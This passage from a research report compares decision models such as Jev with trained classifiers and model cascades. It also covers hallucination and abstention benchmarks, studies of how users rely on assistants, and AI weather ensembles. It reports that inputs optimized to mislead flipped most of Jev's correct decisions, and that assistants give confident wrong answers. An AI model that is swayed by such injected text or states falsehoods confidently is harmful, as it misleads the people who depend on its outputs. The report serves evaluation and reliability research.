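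A caller sends Jev some text or data with one or more questions. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a Choice question selects from a list of options, a Score question places the input on an ordered scale, and a Noul question returns the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a recorded request about a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund.

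Almeida claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, that it answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, and that it "can't hallucinate". The last claim is true only in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return an option the caller did not declare. It can still give a high probability to the wrong option. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens, and output is free.

TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the reward, the training data or the model's architecture. Tang and Zheng (2026) note in *Typed Decision Models* that TypeSafe has not published results on public benchmarks. Its own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two leading language models.

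Choice and Score questions also return a separate "confidence", which is easy to mistake for a probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for a question with $K$ options:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest option probability. With two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.90. With four options, it becomes 0.93. A developer who works out a threshold from costs therefore has to apply it to the probability, or the program will send too many cases to review.

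### Copies, rivals and public projects

Other developers copied the interface within days. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September, which named at least 15 open systems of this kind. Several of these systems use an ordinary language model. Their prompt labels each option with a letter, and the program reads the model's probabilities for those letters at the point where the answer would begin, then rescales them to add up to one. Some versions, such as SemIf, leave the language model unchanged, while others, such as Kev and Laya, train a new scoring component (*AnyJev Technical Report*, 2026).

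Researchers used option probabilities in this way long before Jev. In one comparison that Tang and Zheng describe, a purpose-built output layer and the ordinary one both averaged 76.1% accuracy with the same underlying model and training. Most of the papers they reviewed did not test the simpler, ordinary layer, so any advantage reported in those papers cannot be attributed to the new interface.

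Large companies followed in October. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 at the same price as Jev, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026) announced a similar service from OpenAI on Microsoft's cloud. A Korean developer forum post, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), reports that Microsoft's model averaged 83.5% accuracy on 36 benchmarks that Microsoft chose, compared with 82.3% for Jev. The post also gives results from the independent leaderboard JevBench, where Microsoft's model came seventh of 14 with a score of 70.8, behind Jev with 77.1. In *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, Smith (2026) advises companies to test calibration on their own labelled data.

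In *Jev in the Wild*, Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) counted 2,170 public GitHub projects that used Jev by 22 September. Developers had created 1,865 of these in the week after the release and had added Jev to the other 305, which already existed. The researchers searched GitHub for mentions of Jev and its software, then used a language-model agent to check that each project used Jev for a concrete task.

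About 77% of the projects used Jev to judge whether an input had some property, and 31% used it to choose an action. One project has Jev check a coding agent's commands before they run, and flags any that might delete data or go beyond the user's request. By default, it only displays a warning, and the command can still run. Another project identifies pages of tax forms and can hold back those identified with low confidence.

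This count shows that many developers wanted to try the model. It does not measure how often the projects call Jev or whether anyone relies on them, and it leaves out private and commercial software. Games and simulations make up 227 of the projects, and another 175 are software kits and tools, although the selection rules excluded generic kits and tools. The 305 projects that existed before Jev are better evidence of demand because they already had a purpose.

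Even those developers may have wanted a fast, cheap classifier more than trustworthy probabilities. Of the papers Tang and Zheng reviewed, 11 either used a decision model to replace a single step in a larger system or tested one on standalone questions of that kind. Only one of the 11 reported a fallback for doubtful cases.

### Decision models compared with trained classifiers

Rafe and Das sent the same questions to Jev, seven versions of five open decision models, and four open language models that generate text. They also trained conventional classifiers on labelled examples of each task. The main tests were:

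- 2,000 decisions in simulated business workflows, such as invoice processing and security incidents
- 600 requests to a virtual assistant with 150 possible intents, plus 200 requests that fit none of them
- four social-science tasks with about 500 items each, such as predicting whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack

Two further tests used banking queries with 77 intents and Reddit comments labelled with one of six emotions. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

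| Model | Workflows | 150 intents | Banking queries | Reddit emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 60.4% |
| Kev-9B (open decision model) | 71.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| this-that-model-1.0 (open decision model) | 59.7% | 86.3% | 82.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B (generates text) | 74.1% | 94.2% | 82.1% | 57.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on each task | 79.3% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 75.6% |

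The trained classifier, with fewer than half a billion parameters, had the highest accuracy on every task except a social-science task on which all models did poorly. Among the four tests in the table, its lead was largest on the banking queries and Reddit comments, which people had labelled. Another AI model assigned the workflow labels, so accuracy there measures agreement with that model and may favour a classifier trained on its labels.

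This kind of classifier needs labelled examples, and a developer has to retrain it when the options change. Without labels, Jev was at least as accurate as the open decision models on the workflows and both sets of intents, apart from differences small enough to be due to chance. Gemma matched Jev on the workflows and beat it on the 150 intents. Jev's main advantages over Gemma were speed and cost. A thousand workflow decisions cost about 0.8 cents with Jev and 6.2 cents with Gemma.

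Decision models also avoid the formatting errors that can occur when a model writes out its probabilities. On one emotion task, 382 of Mistral-Small-24B's 498 written replies did not follow the requested format, so the program could not read them. Reading the probabilities directly from the model's output layer raised its accuracy on that task from 24% to 45%.

Accuracy also fell as the number of options grew. Jev scored 99.0% on the assistant requests with five options and 91.3% with all 150. The English version of Laya fell from 85% with 20 options to 2% with 50, because the option descriptions no longer fit in the space the model has for them.

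### Calibration and error rates at a chosen threshold

Jev was well calibrated on the workflows and the 150 intents, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.032, but its ECE was 0.251 on the social-science tasks taken together. Temperature scaling, fitted separately to each of these tasks, reduced that ECE to 0.038. Most of the open models also had much higher calibration errors on the social-science tasks than on the others.

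A correction fitted on one kind of question can worsen calibration on another. Rafe and Das found that the temperature supplied with Kev-9B raised the model's ECE on the 150 intents from 0.051 to 0.377. They attribute the increase to the developers fitting the temperature on questions with few options.

To test how gates would perform in use, the researchers chose thresholds on separate data, aiming for errors in no more than 5% of accepted answers. On the 150 intents, Jev answered 93% of requests and got 4.9% of those answers wrong. On the workflows, it answered only 17% of questions and got 5.8% of those answers wrong, which is above the target. Jev was equally well calibrated on both tests, so the difference comes from how often it could answer with high confidence. On the social-science tasks, only two decision models could answer more than a small share of questions at a 5% error rate,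 and both had one of the tasks in their training data.

A threshold that meets the target on one sample may miss it on new data. For a firmer guarantee, Rafe and Das fixed 50 candidate thresholds in advance and tested each on separate data. They then chose the lowest threshold for which they could rule out an error rate above 5%, after adjusting for the number of tests. If new cases resemble the old ones, this keeps the error rate within the target with at least 90% probability. It also makes the gate more cautious, so Jev answered only 53% of the intent requests, with an actual error rate of 0.9%, and 8% of the workflow questions.

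Requests outside the gate's purpose need a separate check. With the threshold chosen for ordinary requests, Jev still sent to a handler 31% of the requests that matched none of the 150 intents. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced this to 19.5% and barely changed the share of ordinary requests it handled. Without this option, Kev-9B wrongly accepted only 1.5% of the unmatched requests, but it answered just 61% of the ordinary ones.

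### Sensitivity to option names and added text

Each option in a request to a decision model can have a short name and a longer description of when it applies. Rafe and Das tested whether models follow the name or the description. They took questions with two options, named "yes" and "no", and swapped the names. For example, "yes" might then mean that an invoice is not a duplicate, and "no" that it is. A model that follows the descriptions should choose the same description as before the swap.

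On the workflow questions, the swap changed which description Jev chose in 50.5% of answers, while repeating a request changed the choice in only 1.3%. Jev's AUROC for identifying the correct description fell from 0.89 to 0.31, which is below chance. On two of the social-science tasks, the swap changed 84% and 97% of answers.

| Model | Answers changed by the swap, per 100 workflow questions |
|---|---|
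| Jev | 50.5 |
| Laya (English) | 91.3 |
| Kev-0.8B | 14.3 |
| Kev-9B, Nimble-9B, decider-2b and this-that-model-1.0 | 4.2 to 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.2 |

Few developers would deliberately give options misleading names, but existing software may use names that fit their descriptions poorly. Neutral names are a simple remedy for Jev. When the researchers used digits or random letters, at most 2.8% of its answers differed from those it gave with correctly matched names. Four of the open models had low figures, which shows that this weakness is not inherent in decision models. The language models underlying these four were much more sensitive to the swap on the social-science questions, so training had made the four more robust.

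Adding text to the input can also change a decision, even when the right answer stays the same. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which neutral additions changed 2.2% of the decisions that Jev had initially got right, while additions optimized to mislead it changed 61.4%. In 45% of the initially correct decisions, Jev gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7 after the text was added. A gate that reads messages from outsiders could accept a manipulated answer if its threshold is low enough. The experiment tests Jev against a determined attacker, so the 61.4% does not predict how often ordinary messages would mislead it.

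### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

A model cascade sends the cases that a cheap model doubts to a more expensive one. Rafe and Das express its accuracy as

$$\text{cascade accuracy} = A_1 + e \times \Delta$$

where $A_1$ is the first model's accuracy, $e$ is the share of cases passed on, and $\Delta$ is how much more accurate the second model is on those cases. The cascade beats the second model alone only if the first model is more accurate on the cases it keeps.

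On the 150 intents, this-that-model-1.0 was 86.3% accurate and passed 25% of requests to Jev, which was about 26 percentage points more accurate on those requests. The cascade therefore reached 92.7% accuracy at 43% of Jev's cost. Jev alone reached 91.3%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

This first model had an advantage because its developers had adapted it from one trained on examples of the same 150 intents. Kev-9B, which had no such training, passed 56% of requests to Jev. That cascade cost 8% more than sending every request to Jev and was no more accurate.

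Tang and Zheng describe an evaluation in which Jev judged the quality of AI responses and passed doubtful cases to GPT-6. This cascade reached 92.5% accuracy at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which reached 93.1%. In social-science annotation, cascades from Jev to a language model matched the language model's performance at 27% to 56% of its cost.

Cascades help less when both models make the same mistakes. In another study of AI judges, language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on a set of Jev's most confident errors. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the study's best cascade improved on the best single judge by at most 1.5 points. Jev's confidence was also high when it chose the wrong tools for an AI agent, averaging 0.78.

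Planning to pass cases to people requires knowing how many they will have to check. Rafe and Das had earlier used Jev to extract facts from police reports of road crashes. Its probabilities implied that 4.8% of the possible facts were present, while human readers found 2.7%. Correcting the probabilities on separate data reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. For 90% of Jev's flags to be right, people needed to review 0.8% of the flagged records overall, but up to 72% for some individual facts.

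### A narrow model for court communications

An organization with a stable task can also build its own decision model. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), Antunes, Schmith and colleagues at the Brazilian software company Softplan describe one for public legal offices. When a court sends a document, the office must determine which unit should handle it, how urgent it is, and whether the court has granted an injunction. The model runs on the organization's own computers, so the documents can stay there.

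The model supports the same three question types as Jev, but its design is published. It reads the document once, then processes each option without access to the text of the others. A later component compares the options but has no information about their order. The design therefore guarantees that reordering the options does not change the probabilities, however the model is trained.

The program finds the right unit by working down the organization chart, asking a Choice question at each level. Each question can include a "none of these" option. If the model selects this option at the top level, the document goes to a general triage desk. If it selects it lower down, the document stays with the unit already reached. The design does not protect against changes in wording, and Antunes and colleagues did not train the model to recognize other phrasings of "none of these".

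This project is clearer evidence of demand than a new public repository, because the company designed the model for a task that a working system already performs. In preliminary results, a first version trained on real legal documents agreed with the existing language-model classifier on 91% of held-out documents.

That figure measures how often the new model agrees with the existing classifier, not how often it is right. If the existing classifier were right 90% of the time, the new model's accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 99%, depending on which was right when they disagreed. The figure also does not show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated on real documents. Antunes and colleagues leave the full evaluation on real data to a companion paper.

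## How often chat assistants admit ignorance, and how users respond

Chat assistants usually have no filter that withholds uncertain answers, so the model itself has to decline a question or warn the user.

### A test that subtracts wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test of how often models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tried them on leading models to select difficult ones. Models answer from memory, without web search. The team prompts them to answer only if they are confident and tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong.

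Another language model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a statement that the model does not know counts as an abstention. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the two main scores are

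$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point, so under the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not answer correctly, which is different from the share of its answers that are wrong.

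Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions and give no partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 500 |
| Incorrect | 180 | 200 |
| Abstained | 120 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 180/300 = 60% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 180/880 = 20% | 200/700 = 29% |
| Index | 52 | 30 |

Model A has the higher hallucination rate although it makes fewer false statements, because it has fewer questions left on which to abstain.

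The 2025 results were similar. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Haiku declined far more questions, but its answers were no more reliable. Leaving out partial answers, these figures imply that about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

Jackson and colleagues say that the test measures "knowledge calibration", but it does not require models to state their confidence. The results therefore show a model's threshold for answering and how well it selects questions to decline, not whether its stated probabilities are accurate. The error rates are also likely to be higher than in everyday use because the team chose difficult questions.

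### Knowledge and abstention since 2025

When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June 2026, seven points above the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its score on Artificial Analysis' results page was 43 by August, but the company changed the grading model that month, which may explain some of the difference. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 44.

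In October the company replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, removing questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published. The two versions are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and most models score lower on the new one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67.

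The table shows the leading models' accuracy separately from how often they guessed. The shares of wrong answers, and the hallucination rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Fable 5.2, were calculated from rounded scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
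| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (new version) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Higher accuracy accounts for all of the rise in the index from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5. If Fable 5 had kept the older model's hallucination rate of 48%, its index would have been about 49 instead of 43. With the older model's accuracy and its own hallucination rate, it would have scored about −5. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5, since the questions that a more accurate model still misses may be ones where there is good reason to believe its answer.

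Fable 5.1 has a lower threshold for answering than Fable 5. Its accuracy is higher, at 67.2% compared with 65.4%, but so is its hallucination rate, at 72.6% compared with 63.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Per 1,000 questions, that is about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the index did not change. Claude Opus 5 had changed in the same direction in July, when it gained seven points of accuracy over Opus 4.8 and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

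Google's models, by contrast, began to hallucinate less. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was about as accurate, at 55% compared with 56% on Artificial Analysis' results page, but its hallucination rate was about half as high, almost entirely because it abstained more often. On the new version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest of any models.

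A model can easily get a low rate by refusing to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, so it must have declined almost every question it could not answer correctly. The Gemini 4 models are far more capable, yet neither made the top three for accuracy or for the index.

The choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon depends on how serious an error is. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would beat that if it answered about half of the questions correctly. This assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes, but the experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that stating the penalty has some effect.

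### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so each abstention gives up a chance of being right. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), instead tests cases in which declining is the correct response. It combines 20 datasets of questions that nobody can answer as asked. Some have unknown answers, some leave out necessary information, and others rest on a false premise or ask about something that has changed. The researchers made some of the mathematics questions by removing a fact needed for the solution.

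Across 20 models, all since superseded, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training covered. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. The decline after reasoning training is consistent with rewarding only correct answers, since a model trained on problems that all have solutions is never rewarded for recognizing that a problem has none.

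The two tests require different skills. A model can do well on AA-Omniscience by recognizing which obscure facts it has not learned, and still invent a number that is missing from a word problem. Noticing that the number is missing depends on reading the question closely, and factual knowledge would not supply the number.

### What laboratories report

Developers publish some results of this kind in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests at release. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 had an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16, compared with 0.59 and 0.33 for o3. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and incorrect. The smaller o4-mini was worse than o1 on both measures.

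Fewer reports measure calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early exception. It gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on a subset of MMLU before the model was trained as an assistant and 0.074 afterwards. Both figures are based on the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options, which users of the chat assistant never saw.

"Calibrated" can also be used more loosely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams used the model for biology research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its conclusion that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", meaning that it overrated minor variations on existing work. The graders were judging the quality of the model's reports, not comparing stated probabilities with outcomes.

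Companies' own reports are hard to compare because each developer chooses its questions, prompt and rule for counting a hallucination. Outside tests such as AA-Omniscience give every model the same questions, but a score can still include answers from more than one model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable, Anthropic passes it to another Claude model, and Artificial Analysis includes that model's answers in Fable's score.

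### How far people overestimate an assistant

An assistant's ability to estimate its own uncertainty helps users only if they notice when it is uncertain. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which they took from its token probabilities. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions.

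People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' probabilities were. The explanations left out information the models had about their likely errors.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and reworded them to match the model's confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. The new wording brought people's estimates closer to the models' actual accuracy and helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

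*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment, which measured whether 308 participants adopted a model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Visible contradictions work like the agreement scores researchers calculate from repeated samples, except that the user has to spot them.

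### Whether stated uncertainty improves decisions

Better estimates of an assistant's accuracy do not guarantee better decisions. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a user working alone would get 60 right. A user who accepts every answer gets 90 right. If general warnings make the user ignore 20 answers at random and answer those questions alone, the expected score falls to 84, with 72 correct answers from the assistant and 12 from the user.

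Suppose the assistant attaches warnings to 20 of its 100 answers, including eight of its ten errors. The other 80 answers contain 78 right ones. If the user replaces the 20 doubtful answers with guesses and gets 12 right, the total is 90, the same as accepting everything. If the user can look them up and gets 18 right, the total is 96. Stated uncertainty improves decisions when it separates right answers from wrong ones well and the user has a more accurate source for the doubtful ones.

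In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and their own answers became more accurate. Based on an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the gain to people accepting wrong answers less often, though many still did. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

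Any wording that makes users agree with the system less will improve their accuracy when many of its answers are wrong, but may reduce it when nearly all are right, as in the example above. The experiment shows that hedging can reduce misplaced trust, but it cannot show that the same phrases would help users of a much more accurate assistant.

Marking particular statements may avoid part of this problem. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people researched and compared products with either an ordinary search engine or a language model. People with the model finished faster and did about as well when its information was reliable, but they relied too much on it when it was wrong. In a second experiment, some participants saw colours that marked possibly incorrect information according to the model's confidence.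 These participants spotted errors much more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures, including speed and satisfaction, changed little.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that users relied heavily on a model's answers even when the answers did not express certainty. This matters because the models in the study seldom expressed doubt unless asked. When asked to state their confidence, they were wrong in 47% of the answers they marked as confident.

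All of these experiments used short tasks set by researchers and models that are now old. A person who has used the same assistant for a year has seen some of its mistakes and may judge its answers more accurately, or may have stopped checking them.

### Whether anyone rewards abstention

Leaderboards now reward abstention a little. The launch article for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) made the same case as Kalai and colleagues against tests that don't penalize wrong answers. The company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. Another of the nine, HLE-Diamond, asks models to state their confidence in each answer but scores only whether the answer is right.

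Because the 5% component uses the hallucination rate and not the share of wrong answers, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. For example, a model with 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% abstentions has a hallucination rate of 50%, so it earns 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 points. If it then learns the answers to all the questions it used to decline, it gets 80% right and makes no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% and it earns 8 + 0 = 8 points. Its AA-Omniscience index would rise from 40 to 60.

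Some professional buyers have a clear reason to care about false statements. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, on a test of legal tasks in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A model that produces no document also gets no credit, so the test penalizes errors without rewarding abstention.

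The evidence suggests that ordinary users prefer assistants not to abstain. Zhou and colleagues found that the human preference ratings developers use to train assistants are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Developers who train on such ratings will tend to remove the hedges that helped participants in the experiments. However, raters chose the responses they liked when reading them, before any error had affected them, so the ratings may understate how much people value a warning.

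Users lose some right answers when assistants abstain more. Going from Fable 5.1 back to Fable 5 would spare them one false answer for every right one they lost. A student checking a date might accept that trade, but a programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds might not. In AA-Omniscience, all models are instructed to abstain when unsure, regardless of the user, and the index gives equal weight to losing a right answer and giving a false one.

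## Uncertainty estimates in weather forecasting and medicine

Weather services and hospitals needed probability estimates long before language models existed. A weather service can check a forecast within days, but a breast screening programme may not learn for two years that it missed a cancer.

### Many forecasts from one model

Small errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow quickly, so several outcomes may be plausible a week ahead. In 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and its US counterpart began running their physics-based models many times from slightly different starting conditions, as Kocsis and Baran (2026) recount in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. The runs form an ensemble, and each run is called a member. If 15 of 50 members predict heavy rain for a city, the forecast probability is 30%. The members usually all come from one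 model, unlike those of the deep ensembles described earlier.

The first machine-learned weather models gave a single forecast and learned by minimizing squared error, which favours averages. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a weak storm in both places. Running such a model from varied starting conditions to create an ensemble tends to produce forecasts that are too alike. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) tried this with Google DeepMind's GraphCast and found the resulting ensemble consistently overconfident.

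Their own model, GenCast, makes each member by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators:

1. Start with random noise covering the globe.
2. Have a network refine the noise in repeated passes, using the two most recent weather states, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
3. Add the change to the current weather and repeat 30 times, which gives a 15-day forecast.
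4. Start again with new noise for the next member.

One member takes about eight minutes on one of Google's chips, and members can run in parallel.

ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, adds the noise inside the network and needs only one pass for each six-hour step. Lang and Magnusson say in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this could make it orders of magnitude more efficient than diffusion models. In training, the network makes two forecasts from the same starting point with different noise, and the loss compares both with the weather that followed. The design of this loss determines how much the network learns to make the ensemble's forecasts differ.

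### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. For every temperature $t$, an ensemble gives a probability that the outcome will be at most $t$. The CRPS integrates the squared errors of these probabilities over all values of $t$, so its unit is degrees, and lower is better. For members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and outcome $y$, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, write it as

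$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j |x_j - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_j\sum_k |x_j - x_k|$$

The first term is the members' average error. The second gives credit for spread by subtracting half the average difference between members.

Suppose four members forecast 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C, and the temperature is 23 °C. The average error is 2.5 and the credit for spread is 1.25, so the CRPS is 1.25. Four identical forecasts of 21 °C would score 2. If the temperature were 21 °C, the varied ensemble would score 0.75 and the identical forecasts 0. Spread therefore improves the average CRPS only if errors like the 2 °C error in the first case are common. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is a proper scoring rule.

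With only two members in training, the ordinary formula rewards spread too little because its average includes each member's zero difference from itself. A "fair" version corrects this by dividing by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$. But the fair score is zero whenever one of the two members matches the outcome exactly, no matter where the other lies. Lang and colleagues therefore trained the first version of the model on a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. ECMWF replaced this mixture with a multi-scale loss in the second version.

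### Results against physics-based ensembles

In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. Axios' *New Google AI weather model beats most reliable forecast system* (2024) gives 97.2% for the version published in *Nature*. The spread of GenCast's forecasts usually matched the size of its errors. The figures come from the model's developers, and ECMWF has since halved the grid spacing of its physics-based ensemble.

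Lang and colleagues report that AIFS ENS outperformed the physics-based ensemble by 5% to 20% for most variables above the surface between February and September 2024. Its forecasts for the stratosphere were worse.

Kocsis and Baran's independent test was less favourable. They compared wind forecasts with observations at 9,246 weather stations from September to November 2025. The CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. Both systems did worse than a baseline that used only the 50 most recent observations at each station.

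The choice of variable explains part of this disagreement. Lang and Magnusson also found that the physics-based ensemble was better for wind near the ground, while AIFS ENS was better for temperature there. Kocsis and Baran suggest that grid spacing is a factor. It is about 30 kilometres for AIFS ENS and 9 for the physics-based model.

The direction of miscalibration differed too. Lang and Magnusson found too much spread for several variables higher in the atmosphere, while Kocsis and Baran found far too little for wind at the stations. Both findings can be right because the average wind over a grid cell varies less than the wind at a single mast inside it.

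### Which systems run now

| System | Operator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | Operational since July 2025, version 2 since May 2026 |
| AIGEFS | US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Operational, deployed December 2025 |
| HGEFS (31 AI and 31 physics-based members) | NOAA | Operational, deployed December 2025 |
| Fengqing | China's national weather service | Operational since October 2026 |
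| AIFS-SUBS (up to six weeks ahead) | ECMWF | Experimental |

The Fengqing entry is based on a news report, IT之家's *我国首个全自主可控气象AI集合预报系统“风清”正式投入业务运行* (2026). According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, AIGEFS builds on GraphCast and gives useful forecasts about a day further ahead than the agency's physics-based ensemble. HGEFS, a hybrid of the two, consistently outperforms both.

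*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) supports combining the two kinds of model. The British study blended temperature forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble and the Met Office's detailed UK ensemble, giving the better model at each forecast length a weight of 80%. The blend beat both models at every length from one to five days, but the researchers chose the better model using the same data they used for scoring, which slightly favours the blend. Blending the UK ensemble with either ECMWF system worked better than blending the two ECMWF systems, whose errors were similar.

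Physics-based models are still needed alongside AI ensembles. ECMWF says that its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, runs over ten times faster than its physics-based counterpart and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but AIFS ENS takes its starting conditions from a physics-based system.

### Why daily outcomes make calibration easy to check

An ensemble of 50 members leaves 51 places where the observation can fall: below all the members, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the ensemble is calibrated, each place is equally likely, so about 4% of observations (2 in 51) should fall outside the ensemble's range. If many more do, the ensemble is overconfident. Kocsis and Baran tested on 79 days, with roughly 700,000 forecasts with known outcomes for each forecast length, although forecasts for nearby stations and consecutive days are not independent.

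Forecasters can use the same records to correct the next forecast. A standard method, ensemble model output statistics, replaces the members with a bell-shaped curve whose mean and variance depend on the ensemble's mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $s^2$:

$$\mu = a_0 + a_1\bar{x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2 = b_0 + b_1 s^2$$

If past data give $b_0 = 1$ and $b_1 = 1.5$, an ensemble variance of 4 becomes $1 + 1.5 \times 4 = 7$. The method has few parameters, like temperature scaling, but its correction also varies with the spread of each forecast. Kocsis and Baran used a version for wind speed, which cannot be negative, and refitted it at each station on a moving 60-day window. After this correction, the physics-based ensemble had a significant lead only on the first four days and on day 15.

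Frequent checks also reveal distribution shift. When ECMWF was preparing to upgrade its physics-based model, the first version of AIFS ENS performed worse with starting conditions from the upgraded model. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned the second version on data from the upgraded model and released it on the same day as the upgrade.

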